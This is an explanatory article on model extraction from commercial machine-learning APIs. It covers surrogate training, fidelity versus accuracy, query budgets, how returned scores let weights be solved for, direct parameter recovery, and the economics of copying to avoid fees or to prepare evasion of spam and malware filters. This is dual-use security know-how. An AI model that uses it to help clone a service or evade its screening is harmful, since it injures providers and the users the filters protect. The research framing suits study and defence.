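# Why adversaries copy commercial AI services: avoiding fees, building rivals, cloning scoring and moderation systems, and testing evasion offline

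## What a surrogate of a commercial API is

Many companies sell the use of an AI model but keep the model on their own servers. A customer's program sends an input through an API (application programming interface) and gets an answer back, and the provider usually charges for each query. A service that classifies pictures or rates loan applicants returns a label, such as "cat" or "high risk", often with a confidence score. A chatbot service returns text. Researchers call this arrangement machine learning as a service, and *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) links its appeal to the computing power and expertise that customers would otherwise need.

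Customers of a commercial API can't see the model's inner workings, but anyone who collects enough of its answers can train a second model to answer in much the same way. The second model is called a surrogate, and the model behind the API is its target. Building a surrogate through queries alone is called model extraction or model stealing. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of more than 100 papers, lists "knockoff", "clone" and "student" among the other names for a surrogate, and "victim", "oracle" and "mentor" among those for a target.

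The idea predates chatbots. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied a spammer who sends test messages to an account behind a spam filter and watches which ones get through. They proved that for certain simple filters, a manageable number of these yes-or-no answers lets the spammer work out how heavily the filter weighs each feature of a message. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, applied the idea to paid cloud services. They copied a digit-recognition model on Amazon's platform with 650 queries, which took 70 seconds and cost seven cents, and the copy matched the original on every input they tested. They had trained the Amazon model themselves, in their own account, so the result is evidence that copying was feasible and cheap, but not that anyone was doing it.

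### How an outsider trains one

*Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* (Liang, Li and Pang, 2023) describes the work as a loop of generating queries, sending them to the API and updating the surrogate on the answers. In the simplest version, the outsider collects suitable inputs, such as photographs of faces if the target reads facial expressions, then sends a random selection to the API and stores its answers. The outsider then adjusts the surrogate's parameters until its outputs on those photographs are as close as possible to the stored answers. Finally, the outsider checks how often the surrogate and target agree on photographs not used in training (Liang and colleagues set aside a fifth of each collection). The API's answers serve as labels, so nobody has to label the photographs by hand, which is normally an expensive part of building a model.

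Surrogates of language models are built the same way. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the openly available Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as a stand-in for a commercial target. They sent it prompts from public collections of chat requests, mathematics problems and quiz questions, 1,000 by default, and trained the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the replies to produce the surrogate.

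Surrogates are rarely trained from scratch. When Liang and colleagues copied Amazon's service for judging the sentiment of a text, a surrogate that started with random parameters agreed with the service on 36% of test reviews, while one of the same design that started with general training on public text agreed on 84.5%. Much of a finished surrogate's ability may therefore come from its public starting point, and its raw performance overstates what the outsider got through the API.

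The fair comparison for a surrogate is an otherwise identical model trained without the target's answers. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) made this comparison in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, for an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram pictures. Their best surrogate, trained with the target's answers on a tenth of ImageNet, a public image collection, classified 64.5% of test images correctly. A model trained on ImageNet's own labels instead got 62.5%. The two-point gain equalled about two years of progress on that benchmark at the pace of the time.

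### Accuracy and fidelity

There are two ways to grade a surrogate, and they can disagree. Write T(x) for the target's answer to an input x, S(x) for the surrogate's answer, and y for the correct one. On a test set of n inputs:

accuracy of S = (number of inputs for which S(x) = y) ÷ n

fidelity of S = (number of inputs for which S(x) = T(x)) ÷ n

Accuracy measures how closely the surrogate's outputs match the correct answers, while fidelity measures how closely they match the target's outputs, including its mistakes. Measuring fidelity therefore requires the target's replies but not the correct answers.

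Suppose a moderation service labels ten comments as acceptable or abusive and gets eight right. Copy A gives the same verdict as the service on all ten, including the two mistakes, so its fidelity is 100% and its accuracy is 80%. Copy B judges all ten correctly, so its accuracy is 100%, but its fidelity is 80% because it disagrees with the service on the two comments the service got wrong. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) argues that someone who wants to stop paying for the service would choose B, while someone preparing an attack on it would choose A.

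Fidelity and accuracy constrain each other only loosely. If a copy disagrees with the service on one of the ten comments, its fidelity is 90%. Its accuracy is 70% if the service was right about that comment and 90% if the service was wrong. Accuracy constrains fidelity less. A copy can match the service's 80% accuracy but make its two errors on different comments. It then disagrees with the service on four of the ten comments, so its fidelity is 60%. A surrogate can therefore match the target's benchmark score and still often give different verdicts.

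Fidelity and accuracy also differ in copies of real services. Across the Amazon, Microsoft and Face++ services that Liang and colleagues copied, fidelity ranged from 63% to 85% and accuracy from 49% to 77%, and higher fidelity did not always come with higher accuracy. Their copy of Amazon's expression classifier had its highest fidelity and its lowest accuracy on the same collection of posed faces. This may be partly because Amazon sorts faces into eight expressions and the collection has seven, so a faithful copy will sometimes give an answer that the test cannot count as correct.

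The formula for fidelity has to be looser for text, because two models seldom produce the same reply word for word. Jagielski and colleagues define fidelity using any measure of similarity, although their own experiments count only matching labels. For language models, Liu and colleagues report a surrogate's capability on held-out tasks separately from its fidelity to the target.

### Fidelity on which inputs?

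A fidelity figure is hard to interpret without knowing which inputs were used to measure it. In-distribution data are inputs of the kind the target learned from and that customers send, such as ordinary photographs of clothes for a model that recognises clothes. Jagielski and colleagues trained such a model, then trained copies on its answers, using the same pictures and changing only the random elements of training. The copies agreed with the target on about 93% of ordinary test pictures, 67% of pictures subtly altered to mislead the target, and 60% of random-noise images.

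Even with the controllable sources of randomness also fixed, agreement on ordinary pictures reached only 93.7%, because the graphics chip's arithmetic varies slightly from run to run. An outsider who had the target's entire training set would hit the same ceiling. This result comes from one experiment on a small image collection, where the target was right about 90% of the time, and the exact ceiling will surely differ elsewhere. Still, it is a good reason to doubt that imitation alone ever yields a perfect copy.

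A perfect copy is functionally equivalent to the target, meaning that S(x) = T(x) for every possible input. An outsider who sees only the target's answers can't hope for more than this, because many different sets of parameters produce identical answers. In a common type of neural network, for instance, doubling everything that goes into a unit and halving everything that comes out of it doesn't change the answer to any query.

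Functional equivalence is achievable for some simple models. Jagielski and colleagues achieved it for networks with a single hidden layer, provided the API returned the model's raw numerical outputs at very high precision. They also prove that it is infeasible in the worst case, because some quite small networks respond only to a tiny fraction of possible inputs, which an outsider has to find by trial. For one such network with 30 hidden units and 8-bit image inputs, this takes about 256¹⁰ queries, or 10²⁴. Checking whether two models are equivalent is also intractable in general, even with full access to both. When a paper reports a 100% match with a commercial model, it normally means a match on all the inputs the researchers tried.

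### The query budget

An outsider's query budget is the number of queries they can afford, or can send without the provider noticing. Money seldom limited the copying of simple classifiers in 2016, when Amazon charged $0.0001 per prediction, or one dollar for 10,000. The risk of detection also limits the number of queries. Each query in an extraction attempt may look plausible, but according to *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), suspicion builds up over many of them.

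The benefit of additional queries diminishes quickly. Liang and colleagues copied Microsoft's expression-recognition service with a fidelity of 69% using 256 queries and 83% using 32 times as many (8,192). About 4,000 more queries added only one percentage point.

An outsider can sometimes build a surrogate with fewer queries by also training it on inputs that the target never labels. When Jagielski and colleagues did this with photographs of house numbers, 250 queries gave a surrogate with 95.8% accuracy, better than the 94.3% that ordinary training reached with 4,000. The method requires a large stock of in-distribution data. Someone who wants to use the model on their own data will often have one, but others may have to use unrelated or artificial inputs. The method also helped less against commercial services, where Liang and colleagues found that it raised fidelity by about one point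 for Microsoft and five for Amazon. Choosing the most informative inputs instead of random ones helped even less there, and sometimes hurt.

### Why a score gives away more than a label

How far a budget goes depends heavily on what the API returns. The clearest case is logistic regression, a simple and very common kind of model that turns d numbers about an applicant, a message or a patient into a probability. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds everything up together with a constant β, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

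p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

If the API returns p, the outsider can compute w·x + β, because it equals ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). Each query therefore gives a linear equation in the unknown weights w and the constant β. There are d + 1 unknowns, so the outsider can solve for all of them with d + 1 suitably varied queries. If the API returns only "yes" or "no", each query shows just whether w·x + β is above or below zero. The outsider then has to approach the boundary gradually, changing one input at a time until the answer flips.

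Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average to recover a two-class model of this type using scores, while Lowd and Meek's method needed about 2,050 using only labels. Small neural networks do not reduce to such simple equations, but about 5,400 queries with scores still gave a closer copy than 108,000 with labels.

Withholding the score therefore makes copying harder but doesn't prevent it, and rounding the score hinders copying even less. When Tramèr and colleagues rounded the probabilities to four or five decimals, the attack on multi-class models worked as well as before. Rounding to two decimals weakened the attack, but it still worked far better than the attack that used only labels.

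### What extraction is not

Extraction gives an outsider a different model from the provider's, often much smaller and of another design, without access to the provider's files. Someone who breaks into the provider's servers and steals the weight files, which store the model's parameters, has the original model, so they don't need to train a copy or measure how closely it matches. Side-channel attacks fall between the two. They infer a model's parameters from physical traces, such as the power consumption of the chip it runs on, and need access to the hardware, which an ordinary API customer does not have.

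Recovering training data is a different aim from copying what a model does, and *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Gong and Li, 2025) classifies the two separately. The attacker wants a record that the model was trained on, perhaps somebody's personal details. A surrogate can help with this, and for a few unusual designs, copying the model also recovers training data. Tramèr and colleagues copied one type of classifier whose formula includes some of its training examples, and the copy contained recognisable handwritten digits from the training set.

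Distillation is the related practice that is hardest to distinguish from building a surrogate, because the two are technically the same. It includes any training of one model on another's outputs. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and a provider may allow customers to do the same. The basic attack that Liang and colleagues ran against Amazon and Microsoft is also distillation, and it uses the same formula to measure the surrogate's error. The only difference is whether the provider permits it, and distillation without permission is called adversarial distillation.

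## Copying to use and copying to attack

Tramèr and colleagues listed three reasons why someone might copy a model behind an API. The simplest is to avoid query fees. A customer who pays for access to a model can copy it and then use the copy for free. Customers can also copy models they trained themselves on someone else's platform. In 2016, Amazon and Google let customers train a model on their platforms but not download it. Such a platform may rely on later query fees to recover the cost of training, so it would be left with that cost if a customer copied the model and stopped querying it.

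Adversaries also copy a model to learn about its training data, which may include health records. Many attacks that infer facts about training records work better when the attacker has the model's parameters, so a copy can help. The remaining reason is to evade models that screen for spam, malware or network intruders. Someone who knows how such a model classifies inputs can often get past it.

Jagielski and colleagues instead divide attackers into two kinds. A theft attacker wants to use the copy itself and avoid the expense of designing a model, collecting data and training. A reconnaissance attacker wants to use the copy to learn about the target or attack it. Under this division, avoiding charges is theft, while learning about training data and preparing evasion are reconnaissance. Theft also covers a motive missing from the 2016 list. Jagielski and Papernot describe a thief who reuses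 the copy for financial benefit, which could mean selling a rival product. "Theft" here refers to the copy's purpose, whether or not making it broke a law or a contract.

### How MITRE and NIST classify the motives

Two reference catalogues for security teams classify model extraction differently. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) is a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, and its July 2026 release has two entries that describe model extraction. In *Train Proxy via Replication*, the attacker uses the copy to prepare inputs that will evade the target or swamp it with false detections. In *Extract AI Model*, the attacker wants to avoid paying per query and to take intellectual property. Jagielski and colleagues draw much the same distinction.

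MITRE's ATLAS, however, uses "reconnaissance" to mean gathering information to plan an operation, for instance by reading the victim's published research. Training a copy to attack the target belongs to a later phase called attack staging.

In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a taxonomy that sorts attacks by the security property they violate: availability, integrity or privacy (NIST, 2025). It lists model extraction under privacy because the provider loses confidential information about the model, and it has no separate class for copying to save money.

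| Purpose | Tramèr and colleagues | Jagielski and colleagues | MITRE | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use without paying | Avoiding query charges | Theft | Extract AI Model | Model extraction (privacy) |
| Learning about training data | Violating training-data privacy | Reconnaissance | Infer Training Data Membership, sometimes with a copy | Several data privacy attacks (privacy) |
| Preparing evasion | Stepping stone to evasion | Reconnaissance | Train Proxy via Replication | Model extraction (privacy), then evasion (integrity) |

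The catalogues also differ on which motive matters more. NIST emphasizes reconnaissance, calling extraction "often not an end goal but a step toward other attacks", but gives no count of cases. MITRE, which grades techniques as feasible, demonstrated or realized, grades extracting a model to avoid fees as "realized" and copying one to stage an attack as only "demonstrated". These grades don't measure frequency, but they suggest that copying to avoid fees is better documented.

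### The argument from motive to defence

Jagielski and Papernot think the distinction has practical consequences. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The motive for copying fixes which disagreements between the copy and the target matter.
2. The disagreements that matter fix whether the outsider should aim for accuracy or for fidelity.
3. That aim fixes the method of copying.
4. Therefore, a defender has to say which motive it fears before it can choose a defence.

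In their own, slightly narrower wording, a defender must identify the type of extraction it wants to prevent, and the motive matters because it determines the type.

The paper illustrates the choice of aim with a drawing of crosses and dots scattered on a plane. The target is a straight line meant to separate the crosses from the dots, but two of each are on the wrong side. A green line runs at a slightly different angle but puts every point on the same side as the target does, so it repeats all four mistakes and has 100% fidelity on these points. An orange line separates the crosses from the dots perfectly, so it disagrees with the target about four points. A reconnaissance attacker would prefer the green line, while a thief would prefer the orange one because a thief wants correct answers and has no use for the target's mistakes.

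The green line still differs from the target's line, and the two would give different answers in the narrow wedges between them, where the drawing has no points. Those wedges may matter a great deal to someone preparing evasion, because evasion usually means altering an input until it just crosses the boundary. Jagielski and colleagues therefore say that this attacker needs fidelity on altered inputs. "High fidelity" can mean something different to another reconnaissance attacker, one seeking training records. That attacker needs the copy to match the target on unaltered inputs, including unusual ones, and benefits if it reproduces the target's confidence scores as well as its labels.

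### The limits of copying by training

The link between an adversary's aim and its method depends on the claim that training a copy on the target's answers is enough for accuracy but not for very high fidelity. This may seem surprising, because such training rewards the copy for matching the target rather than for being right. The main evidence is the experiment in which Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained copies on the same pictures of clothes with the same answers.

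Two deliberate sources of chance vary between training runs: the random parameters that the model starts with, and the order in which the training program feeds it the pictures. The researchers matched both to the target's own training, or one, or neither. They ran each version ten times and measured agreement:

| Test inputs | Both matched | Only order matched | Only starting parameters matched | Neither matched |
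|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 93.7% | 93.2% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| Pictures altered to mislead the target | 73.6% | 65.4% | 65.3% | 67.1% |
| Random noise | 65.7% | 60.2% | 59.0% | 60.2% |

Knowing both of the target's random choices raises a copy's agreement with the target on altered pictures by about six points. Knowing only one does not give this gain, and even a copy made with both disagrees with the target on more than a quarter of the altered pictures.

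If two copies trained on identical answers classify a picture differently, chance in training must have decided at least one of the verdicts. Jagielski and colleagues also found that fidelity was easiest to achieve on the most typical examples of each class. The disagreements are therefore concentrated on unusual pictures, where a reconnaissance attacker would probably also look for the target's mistakes.

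Copies of the house-number classifier did better, reaching a fidelity of 97.6% after training on 4,000 answers and many unlabelled photographs. This may be because the task is easier, since the target itself was right 97.4% of the time.

Theory also gives reason for doubt. Jagielski and colleagues cite a proof about deep networks with random parameters. Any method that learns from aggregate statistics of the data, as ordinary training does, needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with the network's depth to imitate such a network. Commercial networks have trained parameters, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly, but it does rule out a general guarantee that enough training will produce a faithful copy.

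Instead of training a copy, an outsider can calculate the target's parameters from its answers, a method researchers call direct recovery. In a common type of network, the output follows a series of straight segments as the input moves along a line, and each bend between segments marks where one hidden unit switches on or off. An outsider can work out the relative sizes of the weights that feed that unit by measuring how the slope changes at the bend in each input direction.

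With this method, Jagielski and colleagues copied two-layer networks of up to 50,000 parameters so closely that copy and target agreed on all 10,000 test digits. With some added training, they reached 99.3% agreement for networks of 400,000 parameters. The attacks took between about 150,000 and 4.8 million queries, and they fail if the provider adds noise to its scores or returns only labels. Jagielski and Papernot report that Carlini and Jagielski later worked with Ilya Mironov to extend direct recovery to deeper networks.

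Direct recovery best supports the argument's conclusion. A provider that returns only labels prevents outsiders from making a near-perfect copy this way, but an outsider who only needs an accurate model can still train one on the labels. Whether returning only labels is enough depends on which kind of copy the provider wants to prevent.

### Hard cases

The argument is weaker when one surrogate can serve both motives. Accuracy and fidelity conflict only where the target is wrong, so if an adversary pursues the wrong one but achieves it perfectly, the copy's error rate on the other is no higher than the target's error rate.

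For the house-number target, a copy's accuracy (how often it is right) and fidelity (how often it agrees with the target) can differ by at most 2.6 percentage points. The best copy had an accuracy of 97.1% and a fidelity of 97.6%, which would satisfy a thief and also an attacker who cared only about ordinary photographs. As Jagielski and colleagues increased the number of queries, accuracy and fidelity rose together, and the same happened with a second collection of small photographs. An outsider's motive determines which of the two to aim for only when the target makes many mistakes or when the outsider cares about unusual inputs.

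High fidelity on ordinary inputs may not require copying. The experiment with the classifier trained on Instagram pictures also used a looser measure of fidelity, based on each model's five most likely labels. On that measure, a model trained on a tenth of the public ImageNet labels, without any of the target's answers, had a fidelity of 85.0%. A model of the same design trained on the target's answers got 86.4%. Good models agree largely because they are both right, so a raw fidelity figure is poor evidence that a model has captured what is peculiar to the target.

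An attacker who wants training data fits the scheme poorly for a different reason. Such an attacker typically tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training set, which is called membership inference. That alone can be damaging, for example if everyone in the set took part in a study of a rare disease. Some methods use "shadow models", which the attacker trains with and without certain records to learn how membership affects a model's scores. MITRE notes that a copy made through the API could serve as a shadow model.

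But the attacker often doesn't need a copy. A simpler method infers that a record was in the training data if the target model's error on it is below a fixed threshold, because models tend to make smaller errors on records they were trained on. According to NIST, when the attacker tolerates few false alarms, this method is about as precise as an early one that trained thousands of shadow models. A provider therefore can't assume that preventing model extraction will protect its training data.

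For evasion, by contrast, a poor copy may be good enough. An input that fools one model often fools another, and more often when the models are similar. The transfer rate is the share of inputs fooling the surrogate that also fool the target. When Jagielski and colleagues attacked their directly recovered networks, the transfer rate was 100% even for the copies with 99.3% fidelity. But an attacker seldom needs every attempt to work. If only 30% of the inputs transferred, and each attempt succeeded or failed independently, five attempts would still give an 83% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure would probably be lower, but the attacker still doesn't need the green line in the drawing, only a line that shares some of the target's mistakes.

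MITRE goes further and lists an off-the-shelf model as a possible stand-in for the target, graded "feasible". An attacker who uses one sends no extraction queries. A faithful copy is useful for evasion but not necessary. NIST is right that preventing extraction can hinder later attacks that depend on knowing the target's parameters, but an attack that works with a rough stand-in doesn't depend on them.

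The purpose of a copy can't always be inferred from the copy itself. Suppose a researcher suspects that a loan-scoring service treats two groups of applicants differently, and trains a copy of it to examine the rule. The copy needs high fidelity on realistic applications, including the service's mistakes, because those may be where the unfairness lies. Someone looking for a way to get bad loans approved would want the same thing, and could send the same queries and train the same model. A provider that prevents faithful copying to stop the fraudster therefore also stops the researcher.

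## Avoiding API fees

A customer that copies a model to avoid fees already buys the model's answers for its own work and would keep buying them if they were cheaper. It doesn't want to sell the copy or use it to attack the original. A firm that relays its customers' requests to another firm's model also saves money by copying that model, but it is closer to a competitor because it resells the answers. Such a customer has no reason to copy the model unless the copy costs less than the fees.

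### The break-even point

Suppose the API charges p per query and the customer expects to need N more answers. Staying with the API will cost p·N. To copy the model, the customer sends q queries, which cost q·p, and spends a one-off amount T on training and engineering. After that, each answer from the surrogate costs c to produce. Copying is cheaper if

q·p + T + c·N < p·N

If p is greater than c, this rearranges to

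N > (q·p + T) ÷ (p − c)

Building a surrogate saves money only if the number of later queries exceeds the upfront cost divided by the saving per query. If a query costs as much to run on the surrogate as the API charges, the adversary never recovers the upfront cost.

A hypothetical company sorts incoming messages by topic, using an API that charges $0.0011 per message. To build its own copy of the model, it pays $55 for 50,000 queries and $9,000 for training and engineering. The copy costs $0.0002 per message to run, which saves $0.0009 per message. The company therefore recovers its $9,055 after about 10.1 million messages, or about ten months at a million a month.

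The queries account for less than 1% of the upfront cost. Doubling the number of queries would delay break-even by two days, whereas doubling the engineering cost would delay it by ten months. A provider also can't deter this customer by raising its price, because the 50,000 copying queries would cost more but the customer would save more on millions of later ones.

T is easy to underestimate because someone has to maintain the surrogate. If that takes $300 of an engineer's time each month, the monthly saving falls from $900 to $600 and break-even moves from month 10 to month 15.

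The formula also depends on the surrogate's answers being as good as the target's. If e is the extra share of answers that the surrogate gets wrong, and L is the average cost of a wrong answer, the saving per query is p − c − e·L. If the company's surrogate makes one extra mistake per hundred messages, the saving disappears once a mistake costs nine cents. An employee paid $30 an hour earns that in about eleven seconds, and forwarding a misdirected message by hand could easily take longer.

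Liang and colleagues' copies of commercial services disagreed with the originals on far more than 1% of answers, though some of those disagreements will have been the services' mistakes. Copying a service to avoid its fees therefore makes most sense where a small model can do the job nearly as well as the target, or where mistakes do very little harm.

### What copying used to cost

In 2016, Google and BigML, which offered a similar service, let model owners charge other users for predictions. According to Tramèr and colleagues, Google's minimum price per 1,000 queries was $0.50, while BigML's ranged from $0.10 to $5, depending on the user's subscription. The largest of their four attacks on Amazon and BigML copied a decision tree, a model that reaches its answer through a series of questions about the input. The attack took 4,013 queries and 35 minutes, and would have cost about $20 at $5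 per 1,000 queries.

An attacker with ready-made software can train and run models this simple at almost no cost. If the training cost T and running cost c are both close to zero, the break-even condition simplifies to N > q, so the attacker recovers the cost of copying after about as many queries as the copying took.

Larger models needed more queries, but the bills stayed modest. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, built four targets from BERT, a language model that Google had released publicly, and copied them into fresh versions of BERT. Their attacker had no examples of the real task. It sent text from Wikipedia with some of the words replaced, and made up questions by picking words at random from the passage. The researchers estimated the bills from Google's prices for similar services:

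| Task | Queries | Estimated bill | Target's score | Copy's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this sentence positive or negative? | 67,349 | $62.35 | 93.1% | 91.4% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 392,702 | $387.82 | 85.8% | 77.8% |
| Find the answer in a passage | 87,599 | $115.01 | 90.6 | 86.1 |
| Answer yes or no from a passage | 9,427 | $5.42 | 76.1% | 66.8% |
| The same, with 50 times the queries | 471,350 | $516.05 | 76.1% | 72.7% |

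(The scores for finding an answer in a passage measure the overlap with the correct wording. The others are accuracies.)

The $5.42 copy was poor value because it had learned very little. Always giving the more common of the two answers would have been right 62.1% of the time. By contrast, a tenth of the queries, worth about $6, produced a copy of the sentiment model that scored 89.6%.

Krishna and colleagues advise against relying on the exact dollar amounts. Many providers allowed some free queries, and an attacker could get more by opening several accounts or by imitating the requests that a public web page sends to the model behind it. But query fees were already a small part of the cost of copying, so with free queries an attacker would break even only slightly sooner.

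### Falling prices

How quickly a copied model pays for itself depends on the API staying expensive. Suppose the message-sorting company's provider halves its price after month six. The company has saved $5,400 of its $9,055 by then, but now saves only $350 a month, so break-even moves from month 10 to about month 16. If the surrogate also needs $300 of maintenance a month from the start, break-even comes roughly nine years after the price cut.

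A steady decline can remove the motive altogether. If the price halves every year and the surrogate's running cost stays fixed, the company breaks even around month 20. The API becomes cheaper than the surrogate around month 30, by which time the whole exercise has gained the company about $600. If the price halves more often than about every eleven months, the copy never pays for itself. (Cheaper hardware would lower the running cost too, which would help a little.)

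A similar published calculation shows how the payback time depends on the API's price. *TRACER* (2026) describes a way to reduce how much text an AI agent keeps in its working context, and compares a $2,800 training cost with the savings on API bills. At 1,000 sessions a day, the method pays for itself in 24 days if the API charges $3 per million tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill), but takes 42 days at about $1.70. The calculation leaves out the costs of servers, integration and maintenance.

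It is harder to say how fast prices fall in practice, because the products keep changing. Google's 2016 minimum came to $500 per million predictions. *Towards Security Threats of Deep Learning Systems* (He, Meng and colleagues, 2019) lists $1,300 per million queries for Amazon's image recognition and $1,500 for Google's. By January 2026, customers could get the same sort of answer from a general-purpose language model by describing the categories in a prompt. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost from about $190 to $2,700 per million requests across four such tasks. These services are too different to give a rate of decline, but the price of a classification had plainly not collapsed.

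The API price also remained far above the cost of running a small classifier. Valdes Gonzalez trained three small BERT-family models for each task and estimated that they cost about $5 to $33 per million requests. Even the cheapest API option cost about 25 times as much as the most expensive small model for the same task.

His figures can serve as p and c in the formula. The table below uses the cheapest API option, GPT-4o with no worked examples in the prompt, and the most expensive of the three small models. It keeps the invented $9,000 for T and assumes one copying query for each text in the task's training set.

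| Task | API cost per million | Small model per million | Requests to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | $843 | $33 | 11 million |
| Subject of an encyclopedia entry | $463 | $11 | 20 million |
| Topic of news items | $276 | $10 | 34 million |
| Sentiment of short phrases | $192 | $8 | 49 million |

A copied model pays for itself soonest on film reviews, because they are long and the API charges by length. At a million requests a month, film reviews are the only one of the four tasks where the copy pays for itself within a year. For short phrases it takes four years, and few customers would count on an API price holding that long. At ten million requests a month, the copy pays for itself within five months on all four tasks.

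The small models' running costs are based on servers that are never idle. At the rates Valdes Gonzalez used, keeping a server on all month would cost about $137 whether it handled a million reviews or none, which is another reason copying doesn't save money at low volumes. He also trained the small models on correct labels rather than on an API's answers, so a surrogate might score somewhat differently, although its running cost would be the same.

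On these numbers, falling prices remove the motive to copy for small and medium-sized customers but leave it largely intact for those with tens of millions of similar requests. Price cuts also matter more before copying than after, because once the company has spent its $9,055, it will keep using the surrogate for as long as the API costs more than running the surrogate.

### Paying the target for labels

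In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that researchers often exaggerate the threat from model extraction, because a copier's costs are comparable to the original developer's. Like the developer, the copier has to find suitable inputs and train a model. The target supplies only the labels for those inputs, which the copier could also buy elsewhere.

Their main evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. They gave the copier a random part of the target's own training pictures, which are close to the best possible queries. With 10% of the training data, the copy classified 79.21% of test pictures correctly, against 95.54% for the target. With 50%, it reached 92.09%. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the copy scored 77.85% with 10% of the data and 81.94% with 50%, against the target's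 83.64%.

Then they trained the same models on the same inputs, using the true labels instead of the target's answers. The results were nearly identical, whether the target returned a probability for every class or only its chosen label. The copies also learned no faster from the target's answers than from the true labels. If the target's answers gave the copies more information than a label does, one of these comparisons should have shown it.

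A copier that lacks suitable inputs can send the target unrelated ones, which helps most when the copier has little data. One with 1% of the CIFAR-10 data improved its accuracy by up to 50% this way, while one with half the data gained at most 1.4%. Shafran and colleagues suspected that this worked only because the target's answers to unfamiliar inputs happen to be informative. When they altered the targets to give plausible but misleading answers to low-confidence inputs, much of the benefit vanished. Text was a partial exception, since Wikipedia sentences and even strings of random words resembled the real inputs closely enough to remain useful.

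This fits the results of Krishna and colleagues on the same sentence-pair task. They sent 392,702 altered Wikipedia sentences and got a copy with 77.8% accuracy, about the same as Shafran and colleagues got with a tenth as many real examples. The comparison is only approximate because the two teams used different sizes of BERT.

Another way to do without real data is to generate artificial pictures, and Shafran and colleagues examine a method that needs 20 million queries. Human labels for all 60,000 CIFAR-10 photographs would cost about $2,400 at Amazon's rates, so this method saves money only if each query costs less than $0.00012. By the same calculation, an adversary with 3,000 real photographs could pay up to $0.80 per query. That limit is too high, because it compares the price of 3,000 labels with the price of 60,000, and even 6,000 labels produce a much worse model than 60,000 do.

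The objection is strong against someone who would otherwise build a model from scratch, but weaker against a customer who wants to avoid fees, because that customer would otherwise keep paying and already has the right inputs. The message-sorting company receives a million suitable messages every month, and if it has stored the API's answers to them, it has already paid for its labels.

The remaining objection is that the company could get its labels elsewhere. Shafran and colleagues quote $0.04 per label for human labelling through Amazon. At that price, labelling 50,000 messages would cost $2,000, and the company would break even after 12.2 million messages instead of 10.1 million. Taking the labels from the API therefore brings break-even forward by about two months. Most of the saving comes from owning a small model, whoever labelled its training data. Shafran and colleagues are right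 that the target contributes little here, but copying it still saves money.

They acknowledge that some labels are hard to buy. Medical data, for instance, is probably expensive to collect and label, so the target may well be the cheapest source of medical labels.

### When the answer is text

Shafran and colleagues tested only classification, where a person can supply the right answer with a click. The target models were also trained on the same data the copier used, so their outputs offered little more information than the labels. Language models that write text differ in both respects. An expert might need an hour to write a good answer to a legal question, so buying human answers is seldom a cheap alternative, and the target was trained on far more text than any customer has.

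The second difference can matter even for images. When Jagielski and colleagues copied a target trained on Instagram images, the surrogate trained on the target's answers did slightly better than one trained on ImageNet's own labels. The finding that true labels work as well as the target's answers therefore probably doesn't carry over to open-ended writing. The need for realistic inputs surely does, but again, a paying customer has them.

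Many customers, however, use language models to sort things into categories, where the objection can be even stronger. On news topics, the small models that Valdes Gonzalez trained on true labels scored an average of 94% to 95% across the categories, while the best prompted language model scored 91%. A surrogate trained on the language model's answers would learn many of its mistakes, so a company with correct labels should use those instead. On film reviews, though, the best language model did better, scoring 96.5% compared with 94.8% for the best small model.

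Recent research treats replacing a large language model with a small one as ordinary engineering. *Poodle* (2025) proposes a system for recurring tasks that searches for a promising small model, trains it on labels generated by the large one, and then uses it instead. Someone avoiding API fees would follow the same procedure, whether or not the provider permits it. The paper also notes that nobody yet knows how to predict how much training data such a replacement needs. A customer therefore can't be sure of q, or of the replacement's accuracy, before spending some of the money.

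*Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026) replaces a language model inside a simulation. One run with the original model took 203,100 calls, 691.5 million prompt tokens and about 93 minutes. At $2.50 per million tokens, the GPT-4o input price that Valdes Gonzalez lists, the prompts alone would cost about $1,700. The replacement model has 13.2 million parameters and was trained in 28 minutes on one consumer graphics card. It can repeat the 102-day simulation in about two minutes without calling the language model.

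It is a rougher model, however. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for each kind of decision, was 83% when predicting one step ahead and 78% when the model had to build on its own earlier decisions within a day. It also doesn't generate text. A surrogate that did would need to be much larger, which raises c, and its mistakes would be harder to count than wrong labels. The case for copying to save money is therefore strongest for language models used as classifiers.

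### Paying less without a copy

A customer with a large bill can also switch to an openly available model and run it on its own hardware. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) calculates when this becomes cheaper than a commercial API. Magistral Small, which runs on a single $2,000 graphics card, broke even after 0.4 to 3 months, depending on which commercial model it replaced. Its performance ranged from about 16% below the commercial model's to slightly above it. Kimi-K2, a much larger open model, needed $240,000 of hardware. Switching doesn't require querying the commercial model to copy it, so a customer should compare the cost of a surrogate with that of the best open model as well as with the API bill.

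This also makes fee avoidance hard to document. A customer that copies a model for internal use has nothing to publish, and its bills shrink just as they would if it had switched to another provider. MITRE grades model extraction as "realized", but that entry covers taking intellectual property as well as avoiding charges, so the grade is weak evidence that anyone has copied a model to avoid fees.

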